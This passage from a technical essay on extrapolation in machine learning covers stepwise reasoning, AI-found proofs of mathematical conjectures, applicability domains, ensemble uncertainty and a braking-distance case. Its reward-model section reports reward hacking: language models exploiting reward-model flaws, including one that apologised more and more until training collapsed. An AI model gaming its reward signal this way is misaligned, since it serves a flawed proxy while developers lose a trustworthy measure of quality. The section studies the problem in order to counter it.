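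The group also kept one operation out of all the training chains, so that the model saw it only as a single step. Accuracy on nine-step problems was then between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. The model copied out the current string and the remaining operations at every step. Without this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

Their main theorem explains why familiar steps matter so much. Let T be the number of steps, k the number of tokens written at each step and B the largest possible loss on a token. Then

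expected loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk / log 2) · Σᵢ (expected loss on step i),

where the sum runs over all T steps. The model needs no examples of the whole problem, only small losses on its steps. The sum can still grow in proportion to T, and Liang's group constructs a case in which it does, because every slip reaches the final answer. If the steps themselves come from a different distribution than in training, the bound gains an extra term for each step. More data of the old kind does not shrink those terms. The difficulty of extrapolation has moved from the problem to the step, and it is still there if the steps are new.

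Qwen3-4B had already been pretrained on a large amount of text before this training, and had probably learned what it means to reverse a string. The test therefore controls which chains appeared in this training, but not what appeared in the pretraining data.

### Conjectures settled in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

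Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The proof starts from number systems that contain many complex numbers of absolute value 1. Shifting a point by such a number moves it exactly one unit, so a set of points that mostly overlaps itself after these shifts contains many unit distances. Erdős's grid uses one such system, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The new proof uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems.

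Nearly all of the parts already existed. Algebraic number theorists had built the required sequences of number systems decades earlier, and others had used them to design error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. The new step was to let the complexity of the number system grow without limit in this problem. Most experts probably believed the conjecture, so the model was not simply repeating their opinion.

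Many more results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 have full solutions and another 27% have solutions in special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of constant width. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than find exceptions.

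On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the day after the announcement.

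In 2020 Elton wrote that certain forms of extrapolation beyond the data "will always be out of reach to deep learning". This was wrong about mathematics, where neural networks have produced correct and important results that no text contained. But Elton's examples of the missing ability were physical theories that predicted unseen phenomena. A proof only has to follow from accepted axioms, whereas a theory of gravity can be consistent and still false, so it must be tested against measurements. Elton also described deep learning as brute-force fitting to large datasets, which leaves out much of how the systems of 2026 work.

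### Breadth and recombination

One possible explanation is that the training data were broad enough to contain most of what a proof needs. The unit distance proof fits this well, as does a remark by the mathematician Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of Sauer's is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, and he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

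Others see more than recombination. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua argues that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used on another famous problem, about the limits of efficient computation. That is evidence against mere imitation of how people solve problems, but weaker evidence that the tools themselves were new, since Claude may have used existing tools in an unexpected way. The Riemann proof also mixes old and new. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then went well beyond him. The proof builds on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis, but it needed a substitute for a step that has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers.

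All this evidence comes from reading finished proofs, and it is easy to find earlier versions of any idea after the fact. A more direct test would be to remove the relevant papers from the training data and retrain the model, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. It would also help to know which problems the models fail to solve. If only the unsolved problems needed new concepts, recombination would look like the main explanation. But OpenAI has not released data on which of the 4,000 problems its model could not solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

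The idea that models succeed by splitting problems into familiar steps has better support, because Liang and colleagues varied the steps directly. However, their problems are far simpler than research mathematics, and the questions listed the operations. Someone trying to prove a conjecture also has to work out which steps to take.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning may teach models to find those steps without anyone supplying them. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the choices behind correct answers more likely. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained this way had to follow a chain of length 12. Its training problems needed at most four steps, but it solved every test problem, including those that needed up to 11. According to the paper's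 full title, this works only with the right data, and here the training set consisted entirely of easy cases. The chain was also the same length in training and testing, so the model did not have to handle longer inputs.

Accuracy is lower on more varied questions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests training a model on basic skills before using reinforcement learning on questions that combine them. On questions that linked five facts, including at least one of a type absent from training, this model's accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on combined questions from the start. Five-fact questions made up about 5% of training, so this length was rare but not new.

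*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found that letting models reason for longer during training can keep improving results outside the training distribution after results inside it stop improving. The paper suggests that repeating the same procedure many times makes it harder to rely on shortcuts that work only on the training problems. It does not claim that this always happens, because some shortcuts survive.

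Checkable answers are common in mathematics and programming but scarce in many other fields. *Understanding AI* therefore raises the possibility that the skill needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond subjects like these.

### Search with a proof checker

A checker can also help after training, by rejecting wrong attempts. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that combined language models with Lean and solved nine open problems posed by Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. Over the last weekend of November, volunteers connected ordinary coding agents to a website that checks their proofs in Lean. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, the site reported 2,616 solved problems. Many of these came from an encyclopedia of number sequences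 and were not famous. Some valid proofs settled the wrong question because someone had mistranslated the problem into Lean.

Search can also work without a formal checker. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and it arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution.

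Still, an outside search procedure was not essential. OpenAI's proof for the unit distance problem came from a general-purpose model that had no system around it to search through proof strategies and produced the mathematics in one go. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt and took about three hours of computing per solution. The models may have tried and dropped many ideas within their own written reasoning.

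Being able to check answers also matters because it can make a model useful even when most of its answers are wrong. The October model made publishable progress on about 9% of its problems, which was a major success because people and programs could check the proofs and discard the failures. A model of braking distances that was right at 9% of speeds above 80 km/h would be useless, because its users couldn't tell from the output which predictions were right.

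### Why a fixed regression model still fails

None of these explanations applies to an MLP or a random forest fitted to one table. Its training data are narrow, and it computes each prediction in a single pass without writing out intermediate steps. No program can check its prediction at 200 km/h, because that would require a measurement at that speed. After training, its weights or leaves determine every prediction, so outside the training range a forest still returns an average of training responses and a ReLU network continues in a straight line.

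A language model can also help by proposing a formula. For braking, it might use the rule from mechanics that the distance grows with the square of the speed, fit one constant to the table, and leave the calculation to an ordinary program. By Rocha's rule, the result then depends on whether the formula is right rather than on how any network behaves far from its data.

That question is still empirical. A language model given only noisy measurements between −π and π is subject to the same limit as other models in telling the sine from its degree-9 polynomial, however good it is at mathematics. It can do better only if it also knows something about the source of the data, such as that they describe a vibrating string.

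## Using a learned model outside its training range

A regression model returns a number for any input, and nothing about its prediction at 200 km/h shows that this speed is outside the training range. Users need another way to tell which predictions to doubt, especially when they search for the input with the best prediction, because that search tends to leave the training range.

### Distance from the training data

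Chemists call the region where a model predicts well its applicability domain. Elton, in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020), proposed that AI systems should include a "warning light" that comes on when an input falls outside this domain. Chemists already have many ways to draw the boundary, and *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for molecules, includes 11. The simplest is a box that spans the training range of each feature. Others use the convex hull, the distance to the nearest training examples, or the leverage

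h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X is the table of training inputs, with the average subtracted from each feature. Leverage is high if x lies far from the centre of the data in a direction in which the data vary little.

Each method has weaknesses. The box misses new combinations of values that are each within range, such as the wet road at 70 km/h in the braking example. Leverage treats the data as a single cloud, so it misses gaps between clusters. With hundreds of features, nearly every new input falls outside the hull, so the check would give a warning almost every time. Elton suggests reducing the number of dimensions first, but that can make points outside the hull appear to be inside it. Nearest-neighbour distance depends on which features are used and how they are scaled.

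A warning against using a model outside its domain can also be useless if the domain is defined by the model's accuracy. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of learned models in quantum chemistry, counts a prediction as interpolation if it turns out to be accurate. By that definition, a model is always accurate inside its domain, but users can't tell whether a prediction falls inside the domain until they have checked the answer.

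The checks often help in practice. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) used a network that predicts a variance along with each value, and most of the network's largest errors fell outside the domain that this variance defined. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes work in which errors were larger where training points were sparser.

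Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, ran a larger test on 7,599 computed structures that mix many elements. For nine pretrained models, they measured how far each atom's surroundings were from the closest match in the training data. This distance correlated moderately with the error in the predicted forces (rank correlation 0.34 to 0.50). The median force error in the most distant quarter of the structures was 1.6 to 2.5 times that in the nearest quarter. The distance did not help predict the error in the predicted energies, where the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.11.

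The size of the error also depended on whether atoms were too close together or too far apart. Du's group compared atoms that were closer together than usual with atoms that were further apart than usual by the same amount, matching the pairs of elements. Force errors were 1.81 to 1.95 times as large for the atoms that were too close, although a distance score gives both cases the same value.

The group also trained a second model to predict the size of the force errors from the chemistry and geometry around each atom. Its predictions were off by 29 units on average, compared with 72 for always guessing the same error. These predictions are much more informative than distance, but the second model needs known errors to train on and can also fail outside its own training range.

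### Disagreement and forest proximities

Another common signal is the standard deviation of predictions from several networks trained on the same task with different starting weights or different samples of the data. The networks agree where the data constrain them and may diverge elsewhere, but networks with the same architecture and similar data often extrapolate in the same direction. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, the networks' disagreement was only 9% of their error.

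Random forests offer a more local signal. Each tree's resample omits some of the training examples, so the forest can predict every example using only trees that were not trained on it. The errors in these predictions are called out-of-bag errors. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) builds an interval around a new prediction from the out-of-bag errors of the training examples with the most weight in that prediction. Across 35 datasets, about 200 of these examples were generally enough for the intervals to contain the true value as often as intended.

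The method assumes that new data follow the same relationship as the training data. It also does not account for how far a query is from the training data, because the neighbours' weights stop changing past the outermost cuts. In the earlier example with y = 2x and training points from 1 to 5, the out-of-bag error at x = 5 is about 2.5. Queries at x = 10 and x = 100 get the same interval, based on that error and those of the neighbours, although the forest's actual errors there are 10.8 and 190.8.

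### Distant queries with known answers

The reverse can also happen, so that a distant query has an answer that the data already contain. Rocha's group demonstrated this with a radial chirp, the function

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²),

whose value depends only on the distance r from the origin and oscillates faster as r grows. They trained on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2, and tested at r between 2.2 and 4, over the same quarter-circle of angles.

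Let u = r². The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84. The sine repeats every 2π, so subtracting 2π or 4π from u doesn't change the answer and sometimes moves a query back into the training range.

| r | Distance beyond the training edge | u = r² | u after subtracting whole periods | Within 1 to 4.84? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 6.25 | 6.25 | No |
| 3.0 | 0.8 | 9.00 | 2.72 | Yes |
| 3.5 | 1.3 | 12.25 | 5.97 | No |
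| 3.9 | 1.7 | 15.21 | 2.64 | Yes |

The data determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries if we know that f repeats in u. A program that searched for short formulas found sin(x² + y²) exactly, and its error on these queries was about 10⁻¹⁶. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on these queries, similar to its error of 4.21 on the others. In both groups, the disagreement among the networks was less than a quarter of the error, so it understated how wrong the ensemble was.

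Settled queries, those with known answers, tended to be further from the training data than unsettled ones. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled query, the settled one was further away 69% of the time, and the networks disagreed more about it 67% of the time. A system that abstained on the most distant queries would therefore have refused mostly settled ones.

Rocha and colleagues give the formula search too much credit when they conclude that only a model committed to an exact rule can identify what its data leave open. The training data cover only 61% of one period, so they never show the function repeating. The repetition comes from the formula, which the search could find because the researchers had included the sine among its building blocks. When they removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula that still clearly outperformed the alternatives. The only sign of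 the error was the formula's poor fit to the training data, which was detectable because the data had no noise.

A much simpler check would also have caught many of the ensemble's errors. The true function stays between −1 and 1, so any prediction that is off by more than 2 must lie outside those limits. Someone who knew the limits could have rejected such predictions without any formula.

### Searching for the best prediction

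People often use a learned model to search for something better than anything in their data, such as a stronger alloy. The search tends to select inputs whose predicted scores are too high, and these are most common where the model's errors are largest.

Suppose a chemist uses a model to screen 1,100 compounds that all have a true score of 0. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for the 1,000 compounds that resemble the training data and 5 for the 100 that do not. The typical (root-mean-square) error across all 1,100 is only 1.8. But the highest predicted score averages 3.2 among the familiar compounds and 12.5 among the unfamiliar ones. If the chemist picks the compound with the highest predicted score, it will therefore almost always be an unfamiliar one, overrated by about 12.5.

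In Elton's work on explosives, a model trained on explosives and propellants gave a sugar molecule a high score for explosive energy. *Applying machine learning techniques to predict the properties of energetic materials* (2018) used a training set of 109 energetic molecules from ten classes of compound. Such a set has few or no inert molecules from which a model could learn what makes a molecule harmless. Tests on held-back explosives would not reveal this weakness, but using the model to search all known molecules would put sugar on the shortlist. Elton adds that programs trained to generate new molecules tend to produce physically impossible ones when pushed outside their training distribution.

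One safeguard is to restrict the search to the model's applicability domain. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) did this in a search for materials that hold their electrons unusually tightly or loosely. It estimated how densely the training data surrounded each candidate and set the boundary where the expected error reached about half the standard deviation of the property. The drawback is that an exceptional material may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the filter would remove it.

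### Reward models

Developers of language models run a similar search at a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the answers become less like the ones people compared.

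An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before any optimisation, the language model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the worst 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but wrongly gives the worst answer the highest score. Because the worst answer is so rare, the reward model looks reliable on ordinary answers. But best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, will choose the worst answer whenever it is among those drawn.

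| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of keeping the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Some optimisation helps because it favours the best answer over the middling one, but further optimisation favours the worst answer, which the reward model overrates. The average predicted reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the answers start getting worse. The worst answer is strictly within the support, since the language model gives it some probability from the start, but human comparisons of it are too rare to correct the reward model.

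Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for the original language model and grows as its answers change. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

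R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Bigger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold rewards. A penalty on the divergence, a standard safeguard, worked no better than stopping the training early.

Gao's group used samples of up to 1,000 answers to choose the first formula, a short one that describes another model's failure to extrapolate. The formula then successfully predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

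How far to optimise depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simple assumptions, including bell-curved true rewards, the average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may exploit the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly: with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. In experiments over that range, the best gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a curve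 in √M explained 80.3%. The exact form of the growth is therefore less certain than the fact that it is slow.

The same pattern appears when the proxy is a language model that grades answers against a fixed checklist. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions and had a stronger judge grade it on a separate benchmark every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random half of the checklist at each step made the flaws harder to exploit and raised the average science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

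Reward models remain easy to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and an answer written to exploit typical reward-model flaws. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most types of flaw. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model being trained with it apologised more and more until training collapsed.

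Ensembles of reward models are a common defence against over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions, one that takes the lowest reward any member gives and one that subtracts a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement. Taking the lowest reward prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with similar accuracy on their training distribution can give very different rewards outside it, which is why disagreement can reveal a problem. Disagreement would not reveal a bias towards apologies that every member had learned from the same comparisons.

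Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements of the new answers addresses the cause more directly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. *Active Learning for Generalizable Detonation Performance Prediction of Energetic Materials* (2026) used a similar method in chemistry, repeatedly adding new molecules to the training data and retraining the model until little further improvement was expected.

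### Known laws and symmetries

Building a known law or symmetry into a model can make its predictions reliable at any distance from the data, but only in some directions. For the function 1/r², Rocha's group also trained networks that received only the distance r. Rotating a point leaves r unchanged, so these networks give the same prediction at every angle. Their error was 0.049 on angles seen in training and 0.046 on new ones. At new distances it was 4.88, twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks, because they still had to learn the dependence on r.

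Hamiltonian neural networks build in a law of motion. The network learns an energy function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, and the model computes the motion from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along any path, H then changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero whatever the weights are. The energy the network computes for a simulated pendulum therefore stays constant. But outside the training range the learned H may differ from the true energy, so the pendulum may still swing at the wrong speed.

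In both cases, the fitted part limits how far the model can extrapolate, as Rocha's rule predicts. Users can list the ways new inputs may differ from the training data and check, for each one, whether the prediction still depends on a fitted part. They also need to know that the law or symmetry holds. For example, a model that ignores angle would be wrong about a force that is stronger in one direction than another.

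### A worked case: stopping from 120 km/h

Suppose a car maker has braking distances for dry roads at 30 to 80 km/h and for wet roads at 30 to 50 km/h. It wants predictions for a dry road at 120 and 200 km/h and for a wet road at 70 km/h. Checking speed and road surface together shows that all three are outside the data. The two dry-road speeds are higher than any in the data. The wet-road prediction is for a speed within the overall range, but the data covers that speed only on dry roads.

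The next step is to write down what each candidate model predicts beyond the training range. On a dry road, the average braking distance at 80 km/h is 35 metres. Above that speed, a forest's prediction stays near 35 metres, while a ReLU network's roughly follows the slope at the edge of the range, about 0.875 metres per km/h. If the brakes apply a constant force F to a car of mass m and speed v, they remove its kinetic energy ½mv² over a distance d = mv²/(2F). The distance therefore grows with the square of the speed, which leaves only one constant to estimate from the data.

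| Speed on a dry road | Forest | ReLU network | Constant braking force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 35 m | 43.8 m | 44.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 35 m | 52.5 m | 54.7 m |
| 120 km/h | 35 m | 70 m | 79 m |
| 200 km/h | 35 m | 140 m | 219 m |

The table also shows where new tests would be most useful. A single stop at 90 km/h would rule out the forest if stops from the same speed vary by about 2 metres. The other two are harder to tell apart. The average of ten stops at 90 km/h would be closer to the right prediction only about two times in three, but at 100 km/h, where the predictions differ by 2.2 metres, it would be closer about 96% of the time. If a test track is not available, the maker can fit both models to stops below 60 km/h and compare their predictions for 60 to 80, though this is weaker evidence about higher speeds.

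Suppose the ten stops at 100 km/h average 54.9 metres. This result supports the constant-force law and extends the data to 100 km/h. The maker can then predict about 79 metres at 120 km/h, and should state that the prediction assumes the braking force stays the same.

That assumption is doubtful at 200 km/h. The brakes would have to absorb more than six times as much energy as in a stop from 80 km/h, and brakes lose force when they get very hot. The real stopping distance could be well above 219 metres, so the maker should test at that speed or give no prediction.

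The law can also give wrong predictions when the road surface changes. Wet stops from 40 km/h average 13 metres, so a stop from 70 km/h would take about 40 metres if the braking force stayed the same. But at higher speeds tyres can start to ride on the water, which reduces the force. The maker therefore has less reason to trust this prediction than the one for a dry road at 120 km/h, even though 70 km/h is only 20 km/h above the fastest wet test. It should run wet tests between 50 and 70 km/h before giving a figure.
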